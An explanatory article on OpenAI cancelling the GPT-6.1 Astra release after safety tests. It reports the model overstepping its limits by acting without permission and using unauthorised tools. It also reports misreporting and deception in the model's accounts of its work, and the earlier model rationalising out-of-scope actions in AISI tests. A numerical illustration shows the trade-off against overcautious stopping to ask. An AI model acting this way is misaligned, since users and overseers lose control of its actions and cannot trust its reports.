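In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users accurately what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision after interviewing Jain, and other outlets' accounts rely on its report.

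Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model could continue a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe. But it had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between these two problems in an interview quoted in Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. OpenAI wants a model that respects its limits but keeps working when a task becomes difficult.

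Made-up numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a stuck model can ask its user for help, which scores 6, or finish the job with an unauthorised tool, which scores 10 for finishing minus a penalty of 5 for using the tool. It asks for help, because 6 is more than 5. If training against laziness raises the score for finishing to 12, the tool option scores 7 and the model chooses it.

Developers could raise the penalty to 20, and the model would ask again. But it will often be unclear whether a tool is out of scope. If there is a 40 per cent chance that it is, using it scores 12 − 0.4 × 20 = 4, so the model stops to ask about a tool it is probably allowed to use. A user who has to answer many such questions may well call the model lazy.

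Training also has to deal with how a model interprets its limits. Eastern Eye reports that in AISI's simulations, the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. AISI had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards for those tests. In some of them, the instructions prohibited anything not listed as in scope, so the second excuse should not have applied. A translation service that searches only among translations would never consider such an action, so it could not make excuses for taking it.

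GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports made its use of tools without permission more serious, because a user who cannot watch every step relies on the model's own account to find out about it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. OpenAI is investigating what caused the problems and hopes to use the same underlying model in future versions of GPT-6.
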